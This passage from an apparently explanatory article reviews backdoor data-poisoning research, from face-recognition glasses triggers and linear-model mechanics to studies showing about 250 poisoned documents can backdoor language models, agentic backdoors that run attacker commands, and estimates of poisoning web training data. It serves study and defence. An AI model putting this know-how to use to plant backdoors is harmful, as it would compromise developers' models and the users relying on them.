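The ten runs are better evidence than the 210 test images, since the images within a run are nearly identical. Ten successes out of ten make it very likely that the attack usually works on this network, but they don't establish that it always does. An attack that failed for one photograph in ten would still succeed in all ten runs about a third of the time.

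### Results with glasses

In the glasses experiments, the triggered test images always had the glasses at full strength. What varied was the strength in the poisoned samples, along with the type and size of the glasses and the number of samples:

| Glasses | Blend ratio in training | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black frames, medium | 1 | 57 | about 90% |
| Purple sunglasses, medium | 1 | 57 | about 90% |
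| Purple sunglasses, medium | 0.2 | 57 | above 90% |
| Black frames, large | 0.2 | 57 | 7.25% |
| Black frames, medium | 0.2 | 115 | 22.13% |
| Every type and size tested | 0.2 | 577 | above 90% |

At full strength, the black frames worked about as well as the sunglasses. At a blend ratio of 0.2, the sunglasses still worked, but the black frames mostly failed, even with twice as many samples. So neither the thin frames nor the faint blending alone was enough to defeat the attack.

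Chen and colleagues say that the attack with large black frames and 57 samples "almost fails", with a success rate of 7.25%. That is too low to be of much use to an attacker trying to get through a door, but it is far above the 0.08% that random guessing among 1,283 people would produce, so the model may have learned a weak version of the backdoor.

A few dozen poisoned samples can be enough for an attack success rate above 90% if the trigger is easy to learn, and several hundred were enough for all the glasses in these experiments. The paper's abstract gives a figure of around 50, which holds for the medium sunglasses and roughly for the medium black frames at full strength. That is far too few for faint black frames, and results for the whole-image patterns vary widely with the pattern and the blend ratio.

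The paper is also inconsistent about which sizes of faint sunglasses pass 90% with 57 samples. The main discussion of the results lists large and medium, while the remarks at the end of the same section list small and medium. An earlier description of the method also names the medium size. The figures for the small and large sunglasses are better read from the plotted curves than from the text.

### A white square in 2026

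The experiment by Khan and Abusager with a 3 × 3 white square is a recent check on the general idea. It follows the recipe of Gu and colleagues, so it isn't a replication of the face-recognition attack. The table gives the attack success rate at all three poisoning rates in per cent, with the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Data and model | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
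|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, logistic regression | 98.56 (+0.05) | 98.89 (−0.25) | 98.84 (−0.25) |
| Digits, linear SVM | 99.61 (−0.70) | 99.56 (+0.15) | 99.56 (−1.15) |
| Digits, random forest | 100 (+0.05) | 100 (−0.30) | 100 (−0.50) |
| Clothing, logistic regression | 96.67 (−0.65) | 98.83 (−0.45) | 98.67 (−0.95) |
| Clothing, linear SVM | 99.28 (−0.50) | 99.50 (−0.25) | 99.39 (−3.30) |
| Clothing, random forest | 99.22 (0.00) | 100 (−0.70) | 100 (−0.10) |

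Quadrupling the number of poisoned images made almost no difference to the success rate. With about 1,800 triggered test images for each dataset, the gap between 98.89% and 98.84% is a single image. The lowest poisoning rate was probably already more than enough. Five per cent of 8,000 images is 400, and that share of the training set is roughly 500 times what Chen and colleagues used for the glasses. The experiment therefore confirms that simple models learn an obvious trigger very easily, but it can't show how few poisoned samples they need.

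Khan and Abusager report neither the clean model's rate on triggered images nor a wrong-trigger test. Their very high success rates make a backdoor the most plausible explanation, but the clean-model check would still have been useful, particularly for the logistic regression and the linear SVM. For those two models, they rescaled each pixel before training according to how much it varied across the training images. A corner pixel that is black in nearly every image varies very little, so painting it white gives it a very large rescaled value, which could push even a clean model towards some label. They could easily have tried a white square in a different corner as a wrong trigger.

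A small change in the trigger can also make a replication fail. Dey and Islam tried to reproduce a published attack that used the corner patches of Turner and colleagues, but they put the patch in one corner of the image instead of all four. Their attack success rate was 32.4%, compared with the published 99.9%. Their clean accuracy was 89.94%, almost exactly the published 89.91%, so comparing clean accuracy alone would not have revealed the failure. Their results come from one training run, so the size of the gap in attack success is uncertain.

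### Mistakes that make a result look better than it is

Including target-class images and skipping the clean model can both make an attack look stronger. Several other mistakes can flatter an attack or a defence:

- Choosing the model on the test set. Chen and colleagues kept whichever version of the network had the best test accuracy during training, which makes the reported clean accuracy a little too high. In *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?*, the researchers held back a fifth of the training set for choosing the model and saved the test set for the final measurements.
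- Testing on images that the model has already seen, or on near-copies of them. For the blended patterns, Chen and colleagues put the trigger on faces from "the entire benign dataset", which apparently includes the training images, and they evaluated the glasses in a similar way. It isn't obvious whether this raised or lowered their success rates, because the model had learned the correct names for those faces. The clean accuracy has a related problem. The original collection has only about two videos per person, so many test frames probably came from the same videos as the training frames.
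- Reporting the success rate without the clean accuracy. A broken model that gives every image the target label has an attack success rate of 100%. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% of those at security conferences reported clean accuracy.
- Relying on one training run. Abad and colleagues ran one attack ten times against a range of defences. Clean accuracy was stable for most of the defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated a lot for more than half of them. They recommend reporting the average over repeated runs together with a measure of spread. Dey and Islam used three runs for their main results, and the researchers behind *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* used five.
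- Crediting a defence for stopping an attack that never worked. Many of the papers in the review by Abad and colleagues omit the attack success rate without the defence. If that rate was already 10%, a rate of 8% with the defence is no great achievement. The same goes for detectors. In their own experiments on MNIST, two of the attacks had low success rates to begin with, so they didn't count it against the detectors that they flagged few of those models.
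- Generalising from easy data. More than 73% of the defences in the review were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10. When Abad and colleagues tried a selection of defences on ImageNet-1K, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, most of them either left the backdoor working or destroyed the model's clean accuracy.

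## How training ties the trigger to the target label

Training changes a network's parameters in many small steps. At each step the algorithm takes a batch of training images and calculates the gradient, which is the list of rates at which the loss on that batch changes as each parameter increases. It then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The algorithm treats poisoned and clean samples the same way, so a network learns a backdoor, just as it learns to recognise faces, because doing so lowers the loss.

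### Why the trigger gains weight

One poisoned sample might be a photograph of a stranger wearing the glasses, labelled with the privileged employee's name. The stranger's face is evidence against that label, so the loss on the image is high. The network could lower it by memorising that this face goes with the name, which helps only with that image, but treating the glasses as evidence for the name lowers the loss on every poisoned sample at once. When the algorithm adds up the gradients, the changes specific to individual faces partly cancel out, while the changes that link the glasses to the name accumulate.

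Clean images could reverse this only if they contained the trigger under other labels. In a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results, an image changes each weight in proportion to the value of the corresponding pixel, so a pixel with the value 0 causes no change. The corner that Gu and colleagues used for their digits was dark in every clean image, so the clean digits did not change the corner's weights. In Chen and colleagues' tests, however, some people in the clean photographs presumably wore glasses, and those images would weaken any link between glasses in general and one name. This may partly explain why the wrong glasses never worked.

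Clean-label poisoning puts much less pressure on the model to learn the trigger, because the loss on a correctly labelled image is low even without it. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) notes that clean-label attacks need many more poisoned samples than dirty-label attacks.

### A linear example

Suppose a model calculates a score for the target label and gives that label whenever the score is above 0. In a typical poisoned image, the rest of the image contributes −4. The trigger contributes its weight w multiplied by its strength a:

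score = −4 + w·a

Training raises w until the loss on the poisoned images is small. Suppose it stops once the trigger contributes 6, which makes the score 2. The weight is then 6/a, so a fainter trigger ends up with a larger weight:

| Strength in training | Weight | Score at test strength 0.2 | Score at test strength 0.5 | Score at test strength 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 30 | 2 | 11 | 26 |
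| 0.5 | 12 | −1.6 | 2 | 8 |

At a test strength of 0.2, the trigger contributes 30 × 0.2 = 6 in the model trained on the faint version, which outweighs the −4, so the attack succeeds. In the model trained on the stronger version, it contributes only 12 × 0.2 = 2.4, so the attack fails. At full strength both attacks succeed. The training strength therefore matters most when the attacker can show only a weak trigger at test time. Chen and colleagues used different blend ratios in training and testing, so their results can be used to check this prediction in a real network.

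In a linear model, the trigger adds the same amount to the score whatever else is in the image, so one trigger can't make the model swap the labels of two classes. To get that swap, *Backdoor Learning Curves* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2021) used a separate trigger for each class. The all-to-all attack of Gu and colleagues used a single trigger for all ten digits, so it needs a non-linear network.

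### Why a very faint trigger fails

By the arithmetic above, a trigger with a strength of 0.02 would get a weight of 300 and create the most sensitive backdoor. In practice, developers usually add a penalty for large weights to the loss, a form of regularisation that helps keep a model from fitting accidental patterns in the training set.

Suppose 5% of the samples are poisoned and the penalty is 0.00005·w². Under the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−score)), a poisoned image with a score of −4 has a loss of 4.02. Even if the trigger removed this loss completely, the average over the training set would fall by only 0.05 × 4.02, or about 0.2. A weight of 12 adds a penalty of 0.007 and a weight of 30 adds 0.045, both less than the loss they remove. A weight of 300 adds 4.5, more than twenty times the largest reduction it could bring. The best weight for the very faint trigger is about 10. At that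 weight, the trigger raises the score by only 0.2, to −3.8, so the backdoor does not work.

Cinà and colleagues found this effect in experiments. They trained simple classifiers on pairs of classes, such as the digits 7 and 1, with 1,500 training images per pair. They then gradually increased the importance of the poisoned samples in the loss and measured how quickly the loss on triggered test images fell. It fell slowly under a heavy penalty, and faster when the trigger was larger or more visible. With some settings the classifier stayed accurate on clean images while the backdoor mostly failed, though a stronger trigger left fewer such settings. (One sentence in the paper says that for linear classifiers these were the settings with a light penalty. That contradicts the rest of its analysis and is probably a slip.)

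Plots of a linear classifier's weights before and after poisoning show the mechanism about as directly as possible. After poisoning, there were large weights in the bottom right corner, exactly where the trigger was. The mechanism is much harder to see in a deep network, where the effect of a weight depends on its layer.

### The most effective strength in training

A trigger can thus be too strong or too faint in the training data. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, calculated where the best strength lies for a simplified kind of data. Their model has three parts:

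- The clean data have two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input x follows a normal distribution with mean yμ, and a covariance matrix describes how inputs vary around that mean.
- The attacker takes a fraction φ of the training set, all from class −1, adds αv to each input and changes its label to +1. The trigger v is a fixed pattern of length 1. Here α is the strength of a pattern added on top of the image, so it isn't a blend ratio.
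- The learner fits a linear classifier θ by minimising the average loss plus a penalty, (λ/2)‖θ‖².

The theory assumes that the number of training samples and the number of values in each input are both large and stay in a fixed ratio. It also assumes that the trigger has almost no overlap with the difference between the classes. A random pattern approximately meets this condition when the inputs have many dimensions, and Flynn and colleagues argue that small patches usually do too.

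The main quantity is the trigger alignment h(α), the expected value of v·θ. It is the amount by which the score rises for each unit of trigger strength, so it corresponds to the weight w in the linear example. For the squared loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that, up to an error that vanishes as the data grow,

h(α) = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive constants that don't depend on α. The alignment rises until α² = B/C and falls after that. With A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0.25, the peak is at α = 2:

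| Training strength α | Alignment h(α) | Trigger's contribution in training, α·h(α) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |

A simpler calculation shows where this shape comes from. Suppose the rest of a poisoned image always contributes −m to the score, and training can change only the trigger's weight h. It then minimises

(φ/2)(1 + m − αh)² + (λ/2)h²

and setting the derivative to zero gives

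h = φ(1 + m)α / (λ + φα²)

For a faint trigger, λ dominates the denominator, so the penalty keeps the weight small, and a stronger trigger increases it. For a strong trigger, φα² dominates and h is close to (1 + m)/α, the same inverse relation as in the linear example. The constants in the full theory are more complicated because the rest of the classifier also adjusts.

In the full theory, clean images can also limit the trigger's weight. If they vary along the trigger pattern, a large weight there adds noise to the model's clean predictions, which acts like an extra penalty on the weight. The most effective trigger is therefore the pattern along which clean images vary least. Yang and colleagues derived their checkerboard from a similar idea.

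The attack success rate depends on more than the alignment. For a fixed test strength α_test, it is

Φ((α_test·h(α) − h_μ) / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, h_μ measures how well the classifier separates the clean classes, and σ is the spread of the scores. As α grows, h_μ rises. At α = 0 the attack is just label flipping, and the classifier has to distort its treatment of clean images to fit the false labels. A strong trigger lets it fit the poisoned images through the trigger instead. Clean accuracy therefore goes up with training strength, while attack success goes up and then down. For the logistic loss there is no such simple formula, but Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment still peaks at a finite strength and then falls towards zero.

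They tested these predictions on ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, using about 9,600 training images and 2,400 test images of airplanes and automobiles from CIFAR-10. The trigger brightened a 2 × 2 patch in the top left corner of airplane images, which they relabelled as automobiles, with φ at 0.05. They tried 20 trigger strengths in training, from 0 to 1.5, and kept the strength at test time at 0.5, which raises each value in the patch by about 37 on the scale of 0 to 255. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose with training strength, while attack success peaked and then declined. In a separate experiment with whole-image patterns, the attack worked best along the directions in which the images vary least.

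This is good evidence that the effect isn't limited to linear models, but it comes from one architecture and one pair of classes. The proofs cover only linear classifiers, two classes and normally distributed data, and they don't establish where the peak would be for a face-recognition network with 1,283 labels. They also concern triggers added to an image, whereas pasted glasses replace the pixels underneath. The decline occurs at a fixed test strength, so an attacker who can show the trigger at full strength has much less reason to worry about it.

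### When the network learns the backdoor

If the trigger is an easy clue that all the poisoned samples share, the network should learn it early. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* with nine attacks, each poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10. In every case, the average loss fell much faster on the poisoned samples than on the clean ones during the first few epochs. For six of the attacks, the poisoned samples' average loss was almost zero after two epochs. The stronger the attack, the faster this loss fell. Some individual poisoned samples still had a high loss, though.

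*BackdoorBench* (2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, confirms the pattern in most cases. With the small patch of Gu and colleagues, however, the loss on poisoned samples sometimes fell more slowly than the loss on clean ones, even though the network still learned a working backdoor. The suggested reason is that data augmentation disrupts such a small patch. This would also explain why Li and colleagues, who trained without augmentation, found fast learning for the same type of attack.

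*BackdoorBench* also examines the gradients for a blended trigger. Gradients from poisoned samples were larger than those from clean samples and pointed in more similar directions, especially early in training. The mechanism predicts this, since the false labels make the loss high and the shared trigger allows the same change to the model to lower the loss on all the poisoned samples. When only 0.1% of the training set was poisoned, each poisoned sample still had a large gradient, but there were too few of them to dominate the updates.

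The network may still process the rest of a triggered image. In *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information the last hidden layer of a ResNet-18 holds about its input. For each class, this amount rose as the network fitted the data, then fell as it discarded irrelevant detail. It was higher for poisoned samples than for clean ones, and stayed higher to the end. They interpret this as a sign that the network encodes both the trigger and the original content of the image. The estimates need some caution because this kind of information is hard to measure in an ordinary network, and Liu and colleagues had to add random noise to the layers to make the measurement meaningful.

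### Spare capacity

A model can learn a backdoor and stay accurate on clean data only if it has enough capacity to do both. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) formalizes this idea for problems with two labels.

In a simplified example, images have only two pixels, x₁ and x₂. In clean images, x₁ lies between −1 and 1, x₂ is always 0, and the correct label is the sign of x₁. A linear model can therefore give x₂ any weight without changing its predictions on clean images. If the trigger sets x₂ to 1, the score x₁ + 2x₂ is positive for every triggered image and still has the correct sign for every clean one. The corner pixels of MNIST digits are similarly unused because they are dark in clean images.

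Suppose clean inputs fill a disc, and the correct boundary is a straight line through its centre. The model can only rotate the line, and any rotation mislabels a slice of the clean inputs, so the model cannot learn a backdoor and still classify every clean input correctly.

Manoj and Blum call this room the memorisation capacity. It is the largest number of non-overlapping sets of inputs to which the model can give any combination of labels, while agreeing with the correct classifier on clean data with probability 1. For a backdoor, the relevant sets consist of all the non-target inputs with a given trigger added. They prove two main results:

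- If the capacity is at least 1, some trigger works, given enough poisoned samples. If it is at least k, the attacker can plant k different backdoors at once.
- If the capacity is 0, no attack can meet their definition of success.

A linear classifier in d dimensions has a capacity of at least d − s if its clean data occupy only s of those dimensions. When d is large enough compared with s, a random pattern will probably work as a trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know which dimensions are unused. A flexible decision boundary can also provide capacity. If the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and the model can switch labels more often than the correct classifier does, it can memorise one more point for every two extra switches.

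The theorems help explain why large networks are so vulnerable, but they only show what is possible. They assume that some model fits the clean data perfectly and that the learner always finds a model with no errors on the poisoned training set. They don't describe which of the many such models gradient steps will reach. They also assume that the attacker knows the data distribution and the correct classifier, which is far more than Chen and colleagues allow, and they don't cover clean-label attacks. Manoj and Blum show that a more careful learner can reveal the poisoning. If a linear learner limits the size of its weights, and the trigger is small compared with the gap between the classes, then enough poisoned samples leave an error that the learner can't remove, which is a sign that something is wrong with the data.

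Cinà and colleagues provide some evidence on capacity in deep networks. They took two pretrained networks, ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, and trained them further on ten classes of photographs with 5% of the data poisoned. After 10 epochs, the attack succeeded on 41.6% of triggered images with ResNet-18 and 72.0% with ResNet-50. Both networks were at least 95% accurate on clean images. The larger network's higher attack success rate fits the capacity argument, but the test doesn't isolate spare capacity. The attack moved each image to the next class in the list, so the network had to recognise the original class as well as the trigger, and ResNet-50 was also slightly better at recognising the original class.

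## How many poisoned samples are needed

Researchers describe the size of a poisoning attack either as a number of samples or as a share of the training set. The difference matters most for large datasets. Collecting ten times as much data forces the attacker to poison ten times as many samples if the attack needs 0.01% of the data, but it gives no protection if the attack needs 57 samples however large the dataset is.

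### What 57 samples amount to in the face-recognition experiments

Chen and colleagues needed 57 poisoned samples to make the medium sunglasses work. That number corresponds to very different shares, depending on what it is compared with:

| Compared with | Number of images | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| The whole training set | about 600,000 | 0.0095% |
| The images drawn in one epoch | 115,470 | 0.049% |
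| The images under the target person's name, if that person has the average number | 468 clean and 57 poisoned | about 11% |

The largest share is more than a thousand times the smallest. Other papers also use different denominators. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) gives the poisoning rate for clean-label attacks as a share of the target class, so a rate of 0.5 is 5% of a training set with ten equal classes.

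The counts in Chen and colleagues' experiments were 11, 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154. These are 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of 115,470, rounded down. The paper doesn't explain them, but the researchers probably chose percentages of an epoch and then reported the counts.

It's also unclear how often the network trained on each poisoned sample, because Chen and colleagues don't say whether these samples went through the draw of 90 images per person in each epoch. If they did, and the target person had 468 clean images, about 10 of that person's 90 images in each epoch would be poisoned, and the network would train on each poisoned sample about 77 times in 450 epochs. If the researchers instead added all 57 poisoned samples to every epoch, the network would train on each one 450 times. The second reading means nearly six times as much training on poisoned data, so anyone repeating the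 experiment has to pick one reading and report it.

More samples did make the attack stronger. These are the attack success rates for three of the whole-image blends, in per cent:

| Pattern | Blend ratio in training | Blend ratio at test time | 115 samples | 230 | 577 | 1,154 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 0.2 | 83.00 | 91.79 | 99.89 | 99.92 |
| Random | 0.1 | 0.2 | 38.48 | 53.77 | 85.92 | 95.63 |
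| Random | 0.2 | 0.5 | 97.43 | 99.92 | 99.97 | 100 |

The number needed also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues repeated the attacks on VGG-Face, a network that other researchers had trained on 2.6 million clean images, and retrained only its last layer. The random pattern reached a success rate of 99.86% with 11 samples, while the Hello Kitty pattern needed 1,154 samples to reach 92.70%. The random pattern was helped by a higher blend ratio at test time (0.5 against 0.2), but the hundredfold difference still shows that no single number applies to all backdoors.

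These results don't show whether the number of poisoned samples or their share of the training data matters, because Chen and colleagues always used the same clean dataset, so doubling the number also doubled the share. To separate the two, an experimenter has to keep the poisoned samples fixed and change the amount of clean data.

### 250 documents in models of four sizes

The largest experiment of this kind used language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain these models on an enormous collection of text, mostly from the web. Earlier work on poisoning pretraining data assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, which is a huge amount for a large model.

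Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, so the largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smaller sizes at half and double that ratio. For each of the eight combinations of model size and data amount, they scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They repeated every setting with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

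The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict token by token. They had each model continue 300 test prompts with and without the trigger, and compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack, because the text was then noticeably degraded. Unlike the attack success rate, which counts how many outputs went wrong, this measure averages over all the outputs.

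The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked about equally well across sizes even though the poisoned share fell by a factor of more than 20. An attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of the largest model's training text would have to supply about 600 times as much.

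The minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250 poisoned samples, because Souly and colleagues tested no numbers in between, and it could differ somewhat by model size. In the main comparison, larger models were also trained on more clean data. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, which could have offset the dilution of the poisoned samples. The runs with half and double the data test this by varying the amount of clean text fourfold at a fixed model size, but they cover only the two smaller models.

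### Clean data mixed in and clean data added afterwards

Souly and colleagues also continued the pretraining of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a published copy saved halfway through. This time the trigger was meant to make the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of poisoned samples from 0.1% to 5% by changing how many batches contained them and how many each of those batches held. The attack had similar success rates on models trained on the same number of poisoned samples, whatever the share.

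The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed densely into a few batches. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model must train on poisoned data in a certain number of separate steps, and a dense batch uses up many samples in a single step. They doubt that this would matter in a realistic attack, where the samples would be spread thinly.

In another test, copies of Pythia from three points in its training each received ten fully poisoned batches. All three learned the backdoor after about four batches, even though one had seen four times as much clean text as another. But four batches hold about 4,000 samples, so this test can't show whether earlier clean training matters when the attacker has only a few hundred.

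The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a pretrained model to a task. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger would make it answer harmful requests it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the success rate. They repeated this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and also taught it to switch to German. The language switch passed 80% success with 50 to 90 poisoned samples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

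They then searched for simple formulas that fit these results. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, with β poisoned samples in a dataset of n examples, they found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

A success rate of 80% requires

0.9^β = log(1/0.8) / log(n/2)

This gives a β of about 32 when n is 1,000 and about 37 when n is 100,000, so a hundred times as much data requires only about five more poisoned samples. Both values are below the 50 to 90 in the experiments, perhaps because the published constants are rounded, and Souly and colleagues warn that other formulas could fit equally well. The formula is useful mainly for showing that β grows slowly with n.

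The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With 1,000 examples, the number needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers reduced the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value.

Clean data has a much larger effect when it comes after the poisoned data. In the Pythia experiments, continuing to train on clean text for at least 1,700 steps gradually weakened the backdoor, though how much depended on how the poisoned samples had been arranged. In the Llama experiments, 100,000 clean examples after the last poisoned one brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

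Souly and colleagues also trained Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers, to simulate the safety training that developers give a finished model. This almost eliminated the language-switching backdoor. About 100 such examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But these examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a real developer wouldn't know which behaviour to train against.

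### Harder behaviours and different amounts of clean data

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that writing gibberish and switching language are simple behaviours, and that 13 billion parameters is well below the size of the leading models. It adds that the result from Souly and colleagues doesn't prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex way of stealing data. They left open whether complex behaviours need more samples.

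Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a harder case. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer, run a command chosen by the attacker. They poisoned only the pretraining text and then put the models through several stages of clean training, so the backdoor had to survive those too. Each model trained on 100 billion tokens. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the results after all the training were as follows, in per cent:

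| Model size | Trigger that can occur in ordinary use | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1 | 2.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 10.5 |

These success rates are higher than they would be for single attempts, because Hu and colleagues ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. Even so, the rare string had a success rate of only 10.5% in the largest model. That model's training data included about 100 million tokens of poisoned text, more than 200 times as much as in the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues. The attack still sometimes worked on the largest model when only 0.0005% of the data was poisoned, or roughly 500,000 tokens, although the runs with less poisoned data used only one seed each.

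This experiment also helps with the earlier problem of model size and data growing together, because all the models had the same amount of clean and poisoned text. The larger ones still learned or retained the backdoor better. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) found the same trend in a small fine-tuning task, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model needed 23 poisoned examples for a success rate above 90% and a 7-billion-parameter model needed 15 or fewer. The near-constant number of poisoned samples in Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs may therefore partly result from two opposite effects, with larger models needing fewer samples and larger datasets needing slightly more.

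In an independent test, *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The researchers fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to add a hidden, harmful command to its normal work when a certain condition was met. Across 161 runs, they used between 25 and 3,181 poisoned examples and between 795 and 3,181 clean ones, and counted the backdoor as installed if it worked on at least 90% of triggered requests. The backdoor was never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when these made up almost half of the data, but it was commonly installed with about 1,000 or more. The share of poisoned data didn't predict which runs would succeed.

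The threshold Pallakonda and colleagues found is about ten times the number of samples that Souly and colleagues needed for the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo. The models and training settings differ, so the complexity of the behaviour may not fully explain the difference. They varied the amount of clean data only fourfold, a much weaker test of dilution than the hundredfold range in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. Chance had a large effect near the threshold, where four runs with identical data had success rates ranging from 23% to 99.7%. A single failed run near the threshold is poor evidence that an attack needs more samples.

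The share of poisoned examples did affect whether the backdoor stayed tied to its trigger. When poisoned examples didn't outnumber clean ones, 31 of the 36 models with an installed backdoor ran the harmful command on at most 2% of ordinary requests, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did. A tester who measured only the attack success rate would miss this difference.

Adding clean data can make a backdoor stronger. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports an example with handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch in the corner of 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled all 500 as 7. The training set also contained correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, but no clean images of 0 to 4. The trained network classified only 9.8% of patched test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. When the researchers added 9,000 clean, correctly labelled images of 0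 to 4 to the training set, the rate rose to 60.5%, and the network almost never made this mistake without the patch.

The suggested explanation is that without the clean images, every 0 to 4 in the training set had both the patch and the label 7, so the network could predict the label from the digit's shape and ignore the patch. Adding clean images of the same digits lowered the poisoned share but prevented this, because those digits now also appeared without the patch and with their correct labels.

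A similar effect appeared in language models. Clarke and colleagues kept a fine-tuning set at 30,000 examples and varied the share that was poisoned. The attack's success rate was 0% with no poisoned examples, 58.7% with 30% poisoned, and 0% with all of them poisoned. In further tests, adding clean data didn't help the attack if there were too few poisoned examples.

These results qualify the claim that only the number of poisoned samples matters, but the claim probably still holds for face recognition. Chen and colleagues' training set already had hundreds of thousands of clean, correctly labeled faces for the network to contrast with the poisoned ones.

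### Choosing which images to poison

An attacker who can add only a few samples may do better by choosing them carefully. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this on dirty-label attacks in *Diversity Matters*. They argue that a small poisoned set should represent the whole range of clean images, and that methods that score each image separately can waste samples on images that are nearly alike.

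They used an existing network to describe each image by a list of numbers, grouped similar images together, and took the most typical image from each group. On CIFAR-10 they poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images, or 0.04%, and averaged the results over five runs. They did the same on two other image collections, with these attack success rates in per cent:

| Dataset and trigger | Poisoned images | Random choice | Chosen to cover the data |
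|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, patch | 20 | 81.22 | 98.32 |
| CIFAR-10, blend | 20 | 87.30 | 96.40 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, patch | 150 | 83.79 | 93.81 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, blend | 100 | 93.25 | 98.19 |
| Imagenette, patch | 23 | 68.34 | 96.10 |
| Imagenette, blend | 94 | 86.31 | 94.97 |

Choosing varied images to poison was not enough on its own. A grouping method that made sure no image was far from a chosen one tended to pick unusual images, and its success rate with the CIFAR-10 patch was about 51%, well below the rate for random selection.

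Yang and colleagues' experiments show how much choosing images well raises the success rate for a given number of images, but not how many fewer images an attacker would need to reach the same rate. In the main test on CIFAR-10, they varied the number only from 17 to 20. To measure the reduction, they would have had to add randomly chosen images until the success rate matched that of the well-chosen ones. Their attacker can also choose from the whole clean training set, which the attacker in Chen and colleagues' threat model has never seen.

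With a blended trigger, 20 randomly chosen images in CIFAR-10 (0.04% of the data) worked about as well as 94 in Imagenette (1%). So neither the number nor the share of poisoned images needed for one dataset necessarily applies to another. The success rate also depends on the target label. For one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 20 randomly chosen images gave a success rate of only about 45%.

### Outsiders' access to web-scale data

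Face-recognition companies collect their own photographs, so the attacker in Chen and colleagues' example is an insider. Language-model developers take much of their text from the public web, where outsiders can write. In 2023, Carlini and others argued that poisoning such collections was practical. According to Souly and colleagues, Carlini's group estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a large public training set. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites another estimate from that period, that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M would cost about $60. That would be about 40,000 of the collection's roughly 400 million captioned images.

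The Dolma figure warrants some caution. For 6.5% of Wikipedia to equal 0.27% of Dolma, Wikipedia would have to make up about 4% of Dolma. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version. The first share is measured in tokens and the second in documents, and the versions differ, but the gap is large.

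The same 2026 paper also covers web pages outside Wikipedia where visitors can leave comments. It estimates that an attacker could use comments to poison about 0.13% of the documents in Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most of the text in several training sets. Developers filter what they collect, so most comments never reach the final training data. The researchers estimate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents through, and they consider that feasible.

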